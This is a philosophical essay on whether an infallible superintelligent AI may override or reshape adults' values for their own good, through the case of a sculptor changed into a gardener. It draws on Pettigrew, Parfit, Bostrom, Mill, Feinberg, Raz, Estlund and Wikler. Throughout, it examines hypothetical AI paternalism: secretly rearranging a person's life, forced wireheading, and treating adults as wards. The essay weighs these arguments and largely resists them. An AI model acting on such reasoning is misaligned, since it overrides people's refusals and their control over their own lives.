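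In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that this kind of reasoning is always mistaken. In his example, a laboratory cafeteria offers two menus. One starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then gives you the sorbet. The other starts with a pill that makes you hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and then gives you the ice cream. You will prefer ice cream to sorbet whichever menu you choose, but you should obviously choose the one with the sorbet, because what matters is how much you will like what you get. On this view, the gardener's low opinion of the sculptor's life is irrelevant, and we should compare how the gardener rates being a gardener with how the sculptor rates being a sculptor.

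It seems too strong to say that expecting to be glad about a choice always shows that the choice will benefit a person. This reasoning works well for runs and dentist's appointments because they leave the person's values unchanged, so judging the choice by their values before or after it gives the same answer. It fails when the choice also changes the values the person will use to judge it.

Governments face a small version of this problem when they nudge people, for instance by listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein concede in *As Judged by Themselves* (2025) that this test gives no definite answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy either way. The same is true of Marta, who would have been glad whether the AI changed her or left her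 alone.

A person can approve of a change both before and after it and still be worse off for it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines someone who rates being a parent at 128 and remaining childless at 120. If he adopts, he will lose most of his enthusiasm for life and rate parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. He wants to adopt and will be glad that he did, but he would be much better off not adopting, because he would then have a life he rates at 120 instead of 12. An AI that needed only a person's approval before and after a change could therefore make his life barely worth living to him.

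### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls this adaptive preference formation. People's wants shrink to fit what they can get, and they neither notice nor control the change. Elster contrasts this with deliberately shaping one's own character. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have raised a related worry that severely deprived people may report being content because they have learned to expect little, so their contentment doesn't show that they have enough.

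Adaptive preferences also have defenders. Donald Bruckner (2009) argues that a preference isn't irrational just because it adapted to circumstances. Elizabeth Barnes (2009) criticises the view that deaf people who prefer their own lives to hearing ones are like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Harman accepts that their preference is not misguided, but she denies that it shows deafness is no worse than hearing, since a person can reasonably value what has shaped her even if something else would have been better. Her denial depends on the assumption that deafness is considerably worse, which Barnes and many deaf people dispute.

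Bruckner seems right that adaptation isn't a fault in itself. A man who moves to a village because he can't afford the city may find that village life suits him. A natural check is whether he would stay if he could afford to leave. The fox who calls the grapes sour would presumably change his mind if he could reach them.

That check would not catch a superintelligence, which could give Marta a preference that never reverses. Even back in the studio with her tools, she would still want to garden. We would have to look at how she came to love gardening. But even if the superintelligence caused that love, her pleasure in gardening wouldn't be worthless. If a man woke from a stroke with a new passion for painting, it would be odd to say that painting did him no good. Because of how Marta came to love gardening, her approval of the change is poor evidence that it benefited the sculptor she used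 to be, but her days in the garden may still be good for her.

### Counting both selves

Pettigrew's own method treats a person as a collective of selves at different times, and the present self decides for all of them. Suppose Marta's two selves rate the two lives as follows.

| | Sculptor's rating | Gardener's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Life as a sculptor | 8 | 4 |
| Life as a gardener | 3 | 9 |

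Let *a* be the weight on the sculptor and 1 − *a* the weight on the gardener. In a simplified version of the method, life as a sculptor scores 8*a* + 4(1 − *a*) = 4 + 4*a*, and life as a gardener scores 3*a* + 9(1 − *a*) = 9 − 6*a*. The change is better on this method if 9 − 6*a* > 4 + 4*a*, which means *a* < 1/2. With equal weights, the two lives tie at 6.

This version counts the gardener's opinion of the sculptor's life even if the AI leaves Marta alone and the gardener never exists. Pettigrew counts only the selves who exist in each outcome. If Marta stays a sculptor, all her selves rate that life at 8, so it scores 8 whatever the weights. The change then scores higher only if 9 − 6*a* is greater than 8, so *a* must be less than 1/6, which means the gardener must count more than five times as much as the sculptor. Pettigrew's method seems better, since Marta doesn't owe anything to a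 critic who would exist only if the AI interfered.

The gardener may count because our future reasons can have authority now. Parfit thought they do, and Shemmer agrees in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that they sometimes do. It would be foolish to ignore next week's toothache because it doesn't hurt today. Pettigrew holds that a person should normally give each of her selves some weight, unless she finds that self's values morally abhorrent. She may give the most weight to her present self, and little to a future self in whom she doesn't recognise herself.

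An AI could try to justify the change by making the gardener more enthusiastic. If she rated her new life at 128 instead of 9, the change would score 128 − 125*a*, which would favour it even if the sculptor had 95 per cent of the weight. One reply is that the two women may not be using the same scale, and that increasing someone's enthusiasm may not make her proportionally better off. Pettigrew gives another reply, using the example of Fernando, who wants to bind himself to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that in retirement he will prefer to leave it to his children. The more extreme his older self's wishes become, the further they are from his present ones and the less weight they get. This stops the AI from justifying the change by raising enthusiasm only if the weight falls fast enough to cancel the increase, and the method doesn't guarantee that for every way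 of setting the weights.

It also matters who sets *a*. Pettigrew thinks a government needs to find out what weights a person uses, or would use if she thought about it, before it nudges her to change her values. Marta has heard everything the AI can explain and has said no, which is strong evidence that she would give the sculptor at least a sixth.

If hedonism or an objective-list theory is true, the AI can ignore these ratings. The gardener's life might contain more pleasure, or more of the goods on the list, than the sculptor's. That would settle which life was better, but not whether it was better for Marta.

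### Whether the gardener is still Marta

Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that what matters in survival comes in degrees, which challenges most people's assumption that a benefit is equally theirs whenever it comes. A person is psychologically connected to her later self by memories, by intentions she goes on to carry out, and by beliefs, desires and traits that persist. Some of these connections fade in every life, but the AI would break most of Marta's in one night, even if it left her memories intact.

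Jeff McMahan builds on this in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) with the idea of time-relative interests. How much reason a person has now to care about a future good depends on how large the good is and how closely she is bound, by continuity of the brain as well as psychological ties, to the self who will enjoy it. McMahan imagines a twenty-year-old with a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more happy years, but it would erase all her memories and leave her with a different character and different values. Many people would hesitate to take it, and some would refuse, although the life after the treatment would be longer and better.

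Suppose the true theory of wellbeing assigns a value of 120 to forty more years of Marta's life as a sculptor and 360 to forty years as a gardener. Suppose also that her connection to her future self has a strength of 0.9 if she remains a sculptor, but only 0.2 if she is changed into a gardener. The sculptor's life is then worth 0.9 × 120 = 108 to her now, and the gardener's life is worth 0.2 × 360 = 72, even though it is three times as good. The change would be in her present interest only if the strength of the connection stayed above 0.3.

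The exact figures are invented, and the approach has an awkward consequence. If weak connections reduce the reason to care about a future self, a young man may have little self-interested reason to worry about the lung disease he will have at eighty. But the old man's suffering still matters, and the young man may wrong him by causing it, much as he would wrong somebody else. Similarly, the more the gardener resembles a different person from Marta, the less the AI can say that it acted for Marta's own good, and the closer its action is to giving her body to someone happier.

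### Becoming posthuman

The AI might avoid this objection by enhancing Marta's capacities instead of replacing her. Bostrom (2008) defends this kind of change in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. He defines a posthuman as someone whose capacity for healthy life, thought or emotion greatly exceeds anything people can now reach without new technology. He imagines celebrating your 170th birthday stronger than ever, having invented new forms of art and listening to music that surpasses Mozart as much as Mozart surpasses bad Muzak. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be good for most of us to become posthuman.

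Changing a person into someone with a better life might not benefit the person who is changed. Bostrom supposes that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, and that Bloggs agrees. It doesn't follow that turning Bloggs into Haydn would benefit Bloggs, since he would have to lose his memories, goals and personality and might cease to exist. Bostrom thinks becoming posthuman is different because a person could keep these. The case that this would benefit her is strongest if she gains new abilities without losing old ones, changes gradually, freely and competently chooses each step, keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships, and can fit the change into the story she tells about her life. He doesn't insist on every condition, and warns against holding technological changes to a stricter standard than emigration or religious conversion.

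He also accepts that becoming posthuman might be bad for Bloggs overall, even if it made him healthier and wiser, if Bloggs is deeply committed to a wife who would hate the change. The same might be true if Bloggs had a firm, well-considered desire to stay as he was. So even an enthusiast for radical change accepts that a refusal can affect whether the change benefits the person who refuses.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar supports moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). He thinks much of what we value is valuable to us as human beings, and that abilities far beyond the human range would cut us off from it. For example, a woman training to finish a marathon in under four hours may have no use for legs that would finish it in ten minutes. Agar also argues that radical enhancement would change the standards people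 judge by, so the approval of people who have been radically enhanced is a poor guide for everyone else.

Bostrom replies to such worries that someone who learns to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs, and that people with greater abilities can take on harder challenges. He adds that the space of possible posthuman lives is vastly larger than that of human ones, so it would be surprising if ours already contained all the best. That is a good reason to think better lives exist, but it doesn't show that Marta could reach one without giving up the things that make her life worth living to her. Agar's argument seems strong against imposing a posthuman life on someone who loves her human projects, and weaker against offering one to someone who is tired of them and asks to move on.

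### Gradual change and the comparison with childhood

People can change enormously without anyone thinking they have been replaced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love. No single smile, coffee or dinner with a new acquaintance transforms a person, and each stage of the relationship follows from what she wanted at the stage before, but after decades together she may have preferences and projects she could not have imagined at the start.

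An AI could change Marta as gradually as people change by choice, but without her choosing it. If each of ten small changes preserved 90 per cent of her connections to the self before it, and the losses compounded, about 35 per cent would remain after all ten, though no single step would look catastrophic. If the AI secretly picked her friends and her reading to bring this about, she could end up where the overnight change would have put her. Gradual change protects her only if she knows where it is leading and can stop or reverse it.

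Pettigrew describes a better case. Giang is serious about everything and can't see the point of frivolity, but he wishes he valued it a little more. He knows that if he spends time with his friend Gail, he will gradually come to share her outlook. An AI that introduced Giang to someone like Gail, and told him why, would help him change in a way he already wants.

Bostrom's favourite comparison is growing up. Babies become adults who keep hardly anything of their original outlook, and we don't think this is bad for the baby. He says that if people usually matured into posthumans, we would regard failing to do so as a misfortune. Parents and teachers also shape children's desires without their consent, and most children are later glad of it. The AI could claim that changing Marta's desires benefits her in the same way her schooling did.

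The comparison is a fair answer to the claim that deep change is always bad for the person who undergoes it, but a much weaker defence of changing Marta. A baby has no settled values to override. Parents also can't leave a child's values alone, because a child will pick up some values from somebody whatever they do, whereas the AI could have left Marta in her studio. Parents do overrule the desires of a ten-year-old who hates school, but a decent education leaves him able to understand both what he wanted at ten and why they refused, so his later approval carries some weight. Marta's approval carries less, because as a gardener she can no longer see what she saw in sculpture.

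If the AI thinks Marta would be happier in a garden, it could offer to help her love gardening while keeping her love of sculpture. If she then spent less time in the studio, she would be choosing between two things she understood. Or it could offer her a month as the gardener and promise to restore her afterwards with her memories intact. She would then judge the month by a sculptor's values, so she might undervalue it. But she would know far more about that life than she does now, and she could refuse it again.

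## Objections to paternalism when the paternalist knows better

Suppose Marta tries a month as a gardener and still refuses, while the AI knows for certain that the garden would be better for her. Whether it may change her anyway depends on premise 4 of the argument for interfering, that no objection outweighs the gain. Philosophers developed most of the objections with human paternalists in mind, such as parents, doctors and governments. These paternalists can be wrong about the facts, about what will happen, or about what is good for the person. The AI assumed here is infallible, meaning it is never wrong about any of these, so we can ask of each objection whether it still applies when the paternalist cannot be mistaken.

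An objection that fails this test may still be a strong one against paternalism by any human, or by an AI that only claims to be infallible.

### Mill's arguments

In *On Liberty* (1859, reprinted in the Modern History Sourcebook), Mill holds that nobody may forbid an adult to do what he chooses with his life for his own benefit. One of his reasons is that people are the best judges of their own good, because hardly anyone else cares as much about a man's wellbeing as he does, and even the most ordinary man knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can. Neither claim is true of the AI, which aims to make Marta's life go well and can predict how she will feel in ten years.

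Mill says the strongest argument against public interference in private conduct is that it usually goes wrong, because people tend to impose their own tastes and call them morality. He gives the example of the Puritans, who tried to suppress music, dancing and public games wherever they had enough power.

Suppose that overruling someone adds 10 units to her wellbeing if the overruler is right and takes away 20 if he is wrong. An official who is right 40 per cent of the time changes her wellbeing by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8 units on average, so he should leave people alone. He would have to be right more than two thirds of the time to raise her wellbeing on average. An AI that is always right adds 10 units every time.

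Mill also warns against "the logic of persecutors", who say that they may persecute others because they are right, but that others may not persecute them because those others are wrong. An infallible AI could say this truthfully. The warning still holds for humans, since every confident zealot would use the same principle.

Mill's defence of variety doesn't help much either. He says that a man can't get a coat to fit unless it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that fitting him with a life is no easier. This is a good objection to a government that wants everyone to live the same way, but a superintelligence could tailor a different life to each of eight billion people.

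Mill's argument from individuality is harder to answer. He thinks judgement and moral preference, like muscles, grow only with use, and that people use them only when they make choices. He imagines machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers, and thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange even stunted human beings for them. If the AI picks Marta's career, she hasn't exercised her judgement, however good the career is.

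This argument limits interference without ruling it out. If Marta makes a thousand real decisions a year and the AI overrides two, she still uses her own judgement in nearly all of them, and the AI would know which two to override. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1983) points out in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* that Mill shows overriding a choice always does some harm, but not that this harm always exceeds the harm prevented. Even Mill would not let a man sell himself into slavery. Gerald Dworkin similarly concludes that Mill's utilitarian argument supports only a presumption against interfering.

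Mill also says that a person's own way of laying out his life is best "because it is his own mode", not because it is best in itself. If this means that autonomy is part of a person's wellbeing, a large enough gain in other goods might outweigh it. To protect Marta more firmly, Mill's remark would have to mean that she has a right to choose.

### A right to be wrong

Feinberg describes four ways a person's right to run her own life might relate to her good. An infallible AI would have to act differently under each.

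| How the right relates to her good | What the AI may do |
|---|---|
| She has the right only because using it usually serves her good | Override her whenever it knows that her choice won't |
| Interfering always harms her more than it helps | Never override her, because doing so would never benefit her |
| The right and her good both matter, and neither automatically wins | Override her when the gain is large enough |
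| The right is basic and comes before her good | Never override her for her own good |

Feinberg prefers the view that the right is basic, and he models it on the sovereignty of nations. A single foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates its sovereignty, though less seriously than a squadron of jets over its capital. States don't claim a right to impose benevolent interventions on one another, so he asks how one autonomous adult could have such a right over another. Feinberg admits he can't demonstrate that people have this sovereign right over themselves, but he hopes readers will recognise it in how they think about their own lives.

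In his better argument, he asks us to imagine being the person others overrule. If she is wrong about a fact, she will be glad to be corrected. But she may disagree about what is good for her or which risks are worth taking. She may also know that a choice is bad for her and make it anyway, for the sake of other people or a cause.

When an infallible AI and a person disagree about values, the AI knows better. Feinberg says that she still wouldn't welcome the AI replacing her values with its own "better values". This is true but doesn't show that the AI wrongs her, since children don't welcome vaccinations either. Feinberg's stronger point is that self-rule means little without a right to err. If she had this right only when other people might be mistaken, it would merely protect her from their guesses. A right to err has to cover real errors, including those that someone else can identify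 with certainty.

Knowing what is good for someone gives the AI even less reason to interfere when she knowingly sacrifices her own good. Suppose a doctor decides to spend the rest of her career in a remote clinic where she will be poor, tired and often ill. She knows this will be worse for her. The AI can confirm how much worse, but she hasn't made a mistake for it to correct. An AI that stopped her would be assuming that people should put their own wellbeing above everything else they care about.

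Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, calls an absolute right against paternalism "fanaticism". He argues that infringements of any right vary in seriousness. Stealing someone's spare shirt button infringes their property rights only slightly, and a seat-belt law interferes much less with a person's control over her life than a theocracy that dictates every important choice. He thinks we should infringe the right when the infringement is slight and enough of the person's good is at stake. Arneson's objection is harder to answer when the paternalist is a superintelligence, because it could offer an enormous benefit in almost any case.

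Feinberg suggests that a liberal who doesn't want to fight over seat belts could narrow the right so that it gives absolute protection only to critical life decisions, such as what to study, which career to enter, whom to marry, which church to join and whether to have children. This would allow paternalism about seat belts and still protect Marta's life as a sculptor.

It doesn't settle what to do when the benefit is enormous. Perhaps rights give way more easily to prevent a disaster than to provide a bonus. A man's neighbour may break down his door to drag him out of a fire, but not to leave a fortune on his kitchen table. If so, the AI might be allowed to override someone who faced decades of agony, but not the woman who is mildly happy at +3 and could have +9. We would have to define a disaster without comparing her life to what the AI could provide, because by that standard almost every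 human life would count as a disaster.

Another weakness of Feinberg's theory is that, as a soft paternalist, he may not protect a choice that rests on a serious mistake of fact. Human officials can seldom show that someone's way of life rests on such a mistake, but the AI often could. If there is no God, Ruth goes to Mass because of a mistake, and the AI might lock her out while claiming to respect her sovereignty. Feinberg can't want this, since he lists the choice of a church among the decisions the right protects.

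A sensible repair would require the AI to tell Ruth what it knows and then accept her decision, even if she doesn't believe what it told her. Arneson points out that a sovereign nation may base its policies on "dreams and delusions", so the analogy with nations supports giving people more freedom than Feinberg does.

### Whether a true judgement can insult

Jonathan Quong and Seana Shiffrin locate the wrong of paternalism in the paternalist's attitude. In *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011), Quong argues that paternalists act on a negative judgement about someone's ability to advance her own interests, and so fail to treat her as a free and equal citizen. In her 2000 article on courts that refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts, Shiffrin focuses on how the paternalist puts his own judgement in place of another person's, on a matter that is properly hers, because he thinks he knows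 better. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism*, also thinks that an account based on motives fits our convictions about paternalism better than one based on effects such as lost freedom.

Quong's objection is weaker if the negative judgement is true and well founded. A driving examiner doesn't insult a man by failing him because he can't park. The AI is right to think that it can predict what will make Marta happy better than she can. Much of the insult in human paternalism comes from one adult treating another as inferior to other adults, as a doctor does when she tells one patient the truth and hides it from another. The AI needn't do this, because it makes the same judgement about everyone.

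Quong could reply that Marta may be far less able than the AI and still be capable of running her own life, so the AI would insult her by treating her as incapable. This reply seems right, but it depends on how much ability a person needs to run her life, not on how she compares with the AI.

Shiffrin's objection applies even if the AI's judgement is better. Suppose a friend with perfect taste lets herself into your flat while you are away and repaints your bedroom. She knew you would love the colour, and you do. You can still object that it was your bedroom. Daniel Groll (2012) helps explain why by distinguishing two ways of treating a person's will. We can treat it as an important consideration in working out what is good for her, or as settling what to do regardless of what is good for her. An infallible AI doesn't need Marta's opinion to find out what would benefit her, but it may still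 have to treat her refusal as final.

You can complain about the paint only because the bedroom is yours. If your friend had painted her own wall, she wouldn't have insulted you, even if she thought little of your taste. So Shiffrin needs an account of which decisions belong to a person, and Feinberg's right would provide one. In that case, the insult seems to be a result of violating that right rather than a separate reason against paternalism.

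### Authority as a service

Raz's theory of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* seems at first to favour the AI. On his service conception, authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do. Someone has legitimate authority over you if you would act better on your own reasons by following her directives than by deciding for yourself. A glacier guide can have this authority over walkers, because they have reason to avoid the crevasses and she knows where the crevasses are.

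Raz adds the condition that deciding for yourself must not be more important than deciding correctly on the matter in question. This condition matters a great deal with an infallible AI, which would always be the better guide to what people have reason to do. It applies differently to medicine, marriage and religion.

In medicine, the AI will often have authority. If Ines has an infection and the AI knows which antibiotic will cure it, it hardly matters whether she chooses the drug herself. But suppose she is dying and has to choose between six months of harsh treatment and three months at home. Although the AI can tell her exactly what each would be like, it may still matter more that she decides.

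Deciding for oneself usually matters more in marriage. Suppose Ines wants to marry Jakob and the AI knows that she would be happier with Tomas. If she married Tomas because the AI told her to, she would have the better match, but she couldn't tell him she had chosen him for herself. Many people are content to let their parents arrange their marriages, and some might be content to let an AI do it. Ines isn't, but she can still ask the AI for advice, as she might ask her sister.

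Orders can't achieve much in religion. If there is no God, the AI could order Ruth to stay away from Mass, but she would lose her worship and still hold the belief the AI regards as mistaken. If there is a God, ordering an atheist to attend Mass would be just as pointless, because he would attend without believing.

Raz's condition doesn't give absolute protection. If the AI knew that Jakob would kill Ines within a year, deciding correctly would matter more than deciding for herself, and she might have a duty to obey. But that wouldn't settle whether the AI would be permitted to force her.

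In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2007) distinguishes authority, the moral power to require people to do things, from legitimacy, the moral permission to issue commands and enforce them. Even if Ines ought to take the antibiotic because the AI told her to, the AI might not be allowed to hold her down and inject her. If the AI secretly rearranges her life, it isn't exercising authority over her in Raz's sense, because she can't follow directives she never receives.

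### Being right and being in charge

Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, uses the word "epistocracy" for a regime in which those who know best rule. According to *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), an influential argument for it runs as follows:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small elite knows those answers.
3. If political questions have true answers, those who know them should rule.

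So the elite should rule.

If we replace the elite with an AI that knows the moral truth, we grant the first two premises. Estlund rejects the third, which moves from expertise to authority, and calls that move the expert/boss fallacy. Someone may be correct, he says, "but what makes you boss?" He notes that a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent, not from expertise. A surgeon who knows for certain that an operation would help you still can't perform it if you refuse.

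This shows that an argument from expertise to power needs another premise, but it leaves open whether such a premise is true. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund accepts that there can be legitimate bosses but denies that "because I know best" is a satisfactory reason for being one. The economist Bryan Caplan replies, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (2006), that if you really do know best, this seems a much better reason than "because there are more of us". Caplan may be right about majorities, but in Marta's case the alternative to rule by the AI is Marta deciding for herself, not a vote by her neighbours.

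Estlund himself holds that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. Views like those of the crazy or the vicious don't qualify, but a mistaken view can. Even if the pope knew God's will directly, it wouldn't follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

This objection applies even if the AI is infallible, but it might not if everyone knew that it was. Estlund's worry is that people can reasonably doubt who the knowers are. If the AI had been right for fifty years about everything that anyone could check, it would be unreasonable to doubt its claims about bridges or antibiotics. Its moral claims would be harder to check, because nothing as visible as a bridge collapsing would show that Marta would be better off in a garden. So reasonable people could still doubt the AI on many of the questions where it wanted to overrule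 them.

Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses a different reply, from the philosopher Jason Brennan. He argues that uninformed and irrational people should not be allowed to vote because incompetent people shouldn't have power over others, not because experts have a right to rule. That may be a good argument about elections, but it doesn't justify the AI in overruling Marta, who is only trying to run her own life.

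Estlund also objects that epistocracy leaves some people "formally and permanently subjected" to the rule of others, whereas under majority rule a voter is in the minority only on a particular decision. Landa and Pevnick (2019), who quote this passage, doubt that the objection supports representative democracy, even if it supports direct democracy. But the objection would clearly apply to an AI that ruled by right of superior knowledge, since every human would be permanently subject to it on every question.

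### The case for overruling people

People make predictable mistakes. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier (2006) found that members of American health clubs who paid a flat monthly fee of over $70 went an average of 4.3 times a month. They paid more than $17 a visit when they could have paid $10 a visit with a ten-visit pass.

Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, draws on behavioural economics and social psychology to argue that we often choose irrationally, in ways that undercut our own goals. She thinks governments would often help us more by preventing us from acting on those choices. Her argument requires only that the paternalist make fewer mistakes than we do, so it is stronger if the paternalist is a superintelligence.

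But Conly's argument mainly concerns people who fail by their own standards. A smoker who wants to live to see her grandchildren grow up may be making this kind of mistake. Marta isn't, because she wants to sculpt and does. The woman who understands the pleasure device and refuses it isn't either, if she wants a life without it.

A superintelligence would also have less need for coercion than a government. A government might ban cigarettes because it can't talk with every smoker individually. A superintelligence could explain the risks to each smoker, remind them at the right moment, and hide their cigarettes if they asked. Feinberg allows people to give up some of their own future options, so hiding a smoker's cigarettes at her request would not violate her right to autonomy.

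Jason Hanna's *In Our Best Interest* (2018) goes further than Conly, arguing that it is permissible to interfere with someone whenever doing so serves her best interest without wronging others. This view has some plausibility. We stop the uninformed man from crossing Mill's damaged bridge because falling would be bad for him. Falling would be just as bad if he knew about the damage, so it seems odd if his knowledge removes our reason to stop him.

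In a more realistic example from Arneson, some hikers know the dangers of going into the woods in hunting season without bright clothing, but enjoy the risk. Suppose they have to buy insurance that covers any costs, and that a hunter who shot one of them by accident would feel no guilt. Arneson still thinks a law requiring bright clothing would be good, purely for the hikers' sake.

An opponent of Hanna can accept that we always have a reason to prevent the informed man's fall. That reason supports warning him, arguing with him, and offering him another way across, but it may not be strong enough to justify holding him back if he still wants to go afterwards.

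If Hanna is right and the AI is infallible, the only remaining question is what is good for each person. If hedonism is also true, the AI is permitted to wirehead the woman by force. Many people would accept the clothing law but reject forced wireheading, so they need a principle that separates the two. Feinberg's narrower boundary seems the most promising, because whether to spend forty years attached to an electrode is a decision about how to live one's life, unlike what to wear in the woods.

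### Which objections depend on human fallibility

Thaddeus Pope, a legal scholar who defends hard paternalism, counts the slippery slope among the strongest standard objections to it. This is the worry that allowing some paternalism will lead to far too much. The objection depends on the paternalist misjudging where to stop, so, like Mill's first two arguments, it does not apply to an infallible AI.

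| Objection | Does it need a fallible paternalist? | Its force against an infallible AI |
|---|---|---|
| People know their own interests best (Mill) | Yes | None |
| Interference usually goes wrong (Mill) | Yes | None |
| Some paternalism leads to too much | Yes | None |
| People develop by choosing (Mill) | No | Limits how much the AI may decide for them |
| Paternalism presumes that people are incapable (Quong) | Partly | Applies if the AI treats capable people as incapable |
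| The paternalist takes over a decision that isn't his (Shiffrin) | No | Full, if the decision belongs to the person |
| People have a right to run their own lives (Feinberg) | No | Full, though the right may not be absolute |
| Deciding for oneself can matter more than deciding correctly (Raz) | No | Strong in marriage and religion, weaker in much of medicine |
| Knowing best doesn't give anyone a right to rule (Estlund) | No | Strong, especially while people can reasonably doubt the AI |

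## Whether superior minds could treat adults as wards

Feinberg's right to run one's own life belongs to people who are capable of running it. Young children aren't, so a parent may hold a screaming four-year-old still for a vaccination without violating any such right. A superintelligence could try to put adults in the same position:

1. Adults may override young children because children reason much worse than adults do.
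2. A superintelligence would exceed adults by more than adults exceed children.
3. So a superintelligence may override adults.

If this argument works, Marta is a ward, and her refusal to become a gardener counts for no more than a child's refusal to go to bed.

The second premise is hard to deny. Suppose reasoning ability fits on a single scale, on which a young child scores 20, an ordinary adult 100 and the superintelligence 10,000. The adult is 80 points ahead of the child, and the superintelligence is 9,900 points ahead of the adult. The weak point is the word "because" in the first premise. Adults may be entitled to override children because of the 80-point gap, or because children fall short of the ability a person needs to run her own life, say 60, regardless of how far ahead anyone else is. The argument applies to adults only if the gap is the reason.

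### Wikler's question

The philosopher Daniel Wikler raised this problem about human beings in "Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded" (1979), whose title uses the term of its time. Laws often stopped people with mild intellectual disabilities from marrying, signing contracts or managing their own money, supposedly for their protection. Wikler asked why gifted people may not restrict people of average intelligence in the same way, if average people may restrict the less able.

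A gap in intelligence can't be what justifies taking away someone's right to sign contracts. If a man with an IQ of 55 could lose that right because most people score about 45 points higher, then someone with an IQ of 145 could take it away from everyone who scores 100, and hardly anyone accepts that.

Wikler's answer is a competence threshold, a level of ability above which everyone has the same right to decide for themselves. For many tasks, a person can be able enough. If Marta can read a lease and see that she can't afford the rent, she is competent to turn it down, and a genius isn't more competent to do so in any way that matters. If the threshold is a score of 60, a man who scores 55 may need a guardian for his contracts, but Marta, who scores above 60, doesn't need one for hers, however clever the AI is.

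*Epistocratic Paternalism* combines the two ideas, suggesting that taking over is plausibly justified if one person's competence is low enough and the other would do enough better. Young children meet both conditions, and Marta meets only the second. But someone could argue that what counts as "low enough" rises with the size of the improvement, so that 100 is too low when the alternative is 10,000. To resist this, a defender of the threshold must explain why ability above it stops mattering.

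### Equal status above the line

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls bases equal justice on what he calls a range property. Being inside a circle is a range property, because some points are closer to the centre than others but all are equally inside. Rawls thinks people are owed equal justice if they have, to a minimum degree, the capacity to form a conception of their own good and a sense of justice. Everyone who meets this minimum has the range property equally, even though some have more of these capacities than others.

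It isn't obvious why being inside the circle should matter when distance from the centre doesn't. The political philosopher Ian Carter answers that respecting people as agents requires "opacity respect". Once we know that someone has the basic capacities, we should not look inside her to measure how well she reasons before deciding how to treat her. A polling clerk checks a voter's name but doesn't test her grasp of economics. A mind-reading AI could hardly avoid knowing Marta's score, but it could still refuse to let the score affect what she may decide.

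Critics have objected that opacity respect would make ordinary life absurd, because people assess each other's abilities all the time, for instance when they hire a plumber. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, Carter (2019) distinguishes two replies. On a "state only" account, opacity respect governs only how the state treats citizens. On a "twofold" account, individuals must also show it for each other's basic capacities as agents, while the state must show it for some further capacities too. The twofold account protects Marta better, because on the state-only account an AI could claim to be exempt on the grounds that it isn't a state. However, an AI with power over everyone looks much more like a government than like a private individual.

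In his later defence, *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) holds that people construct equal status socially, and that they ought to base it on the range property and not on the varying abilities underneath. If he is right that they ought to do this, equal status is more than a convention, and an AI that acts on moral truth has a reason to uphold it.

Any threshold also separates people who are nearly the same. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, objects that absolute moral rules attach momentous consequences to trivial differences. It seems arbitrary that a woman who scores 61 controls her whole life while a man who scores 59 controls none of his. The obvious remedy is to make the transition gradual, roughly as doctors and courts do when they judge competence for one decision at a time, but this may weaken the protection for everyone else.

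### Competence for a particular decision

Doctors usually test four abilities set out by the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso. The patient must understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to her, reason about the options, and express a choice. She may have these abilities for one decision but not another. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* similarly defends laws on limited guardianship, arguing that such laws give people more freedom without removing the protection they need. Under limited guardianship, a man who can't manage an inheritance might still choose where to live.

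The change from a fixed threshold to one that depends on the task makes a large difference when the guardian is a superintelligence.

| What justifies overriding someone | Child (20) | Adult (100) |
|---|---|---|
| The guardian is at least 80 points ahead | Yes | Yes |
| The person scores below 60 | Yes | No |
| The person scores below what the decision demands, which is 50 | Yes | No |
| The person scores below what the decision demands, which is 500 | Yes | Yes |

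In the last row, the adult is in the child's position. But making a competent decision can take much less ability than making the best one. Finding out which of ten thousand possible lives would be best for Marta might well take 500. Understanding that the AI wants to take away her love of sculpture, and refusing, takes much less. The clinical test concerns this more modest ability. A patient doesn't have to master oncology to refuse chemotherapy, and doctors don't declare her incompetent because they could have chosen better. Some options may be impossible for any person to understand, which is a problem for consent, but people can understand the pleasure device and the garden.

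Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's sliding scale is more dangerous for her. In *Deciding for Others* (1989), they argue that the standard of competence should rise with the harm that a patient risks. A teenager may need little competence to accept a safe operation that would save her life, and a great deal to refuse it. Suppose that the competence score required is 40 plus the number of units of wellbeing at stake. Someone who declines a painkiller and loses 5 units needs a score of 45. The woman who turns down the pleasure device loses 240 units by the hedonist's count, so she needs a score of 280, which no human has. Since a superintelligence could nearly always offer something enormously valuable, nearly anyone who refused its offer would count as incompetent under this standard.

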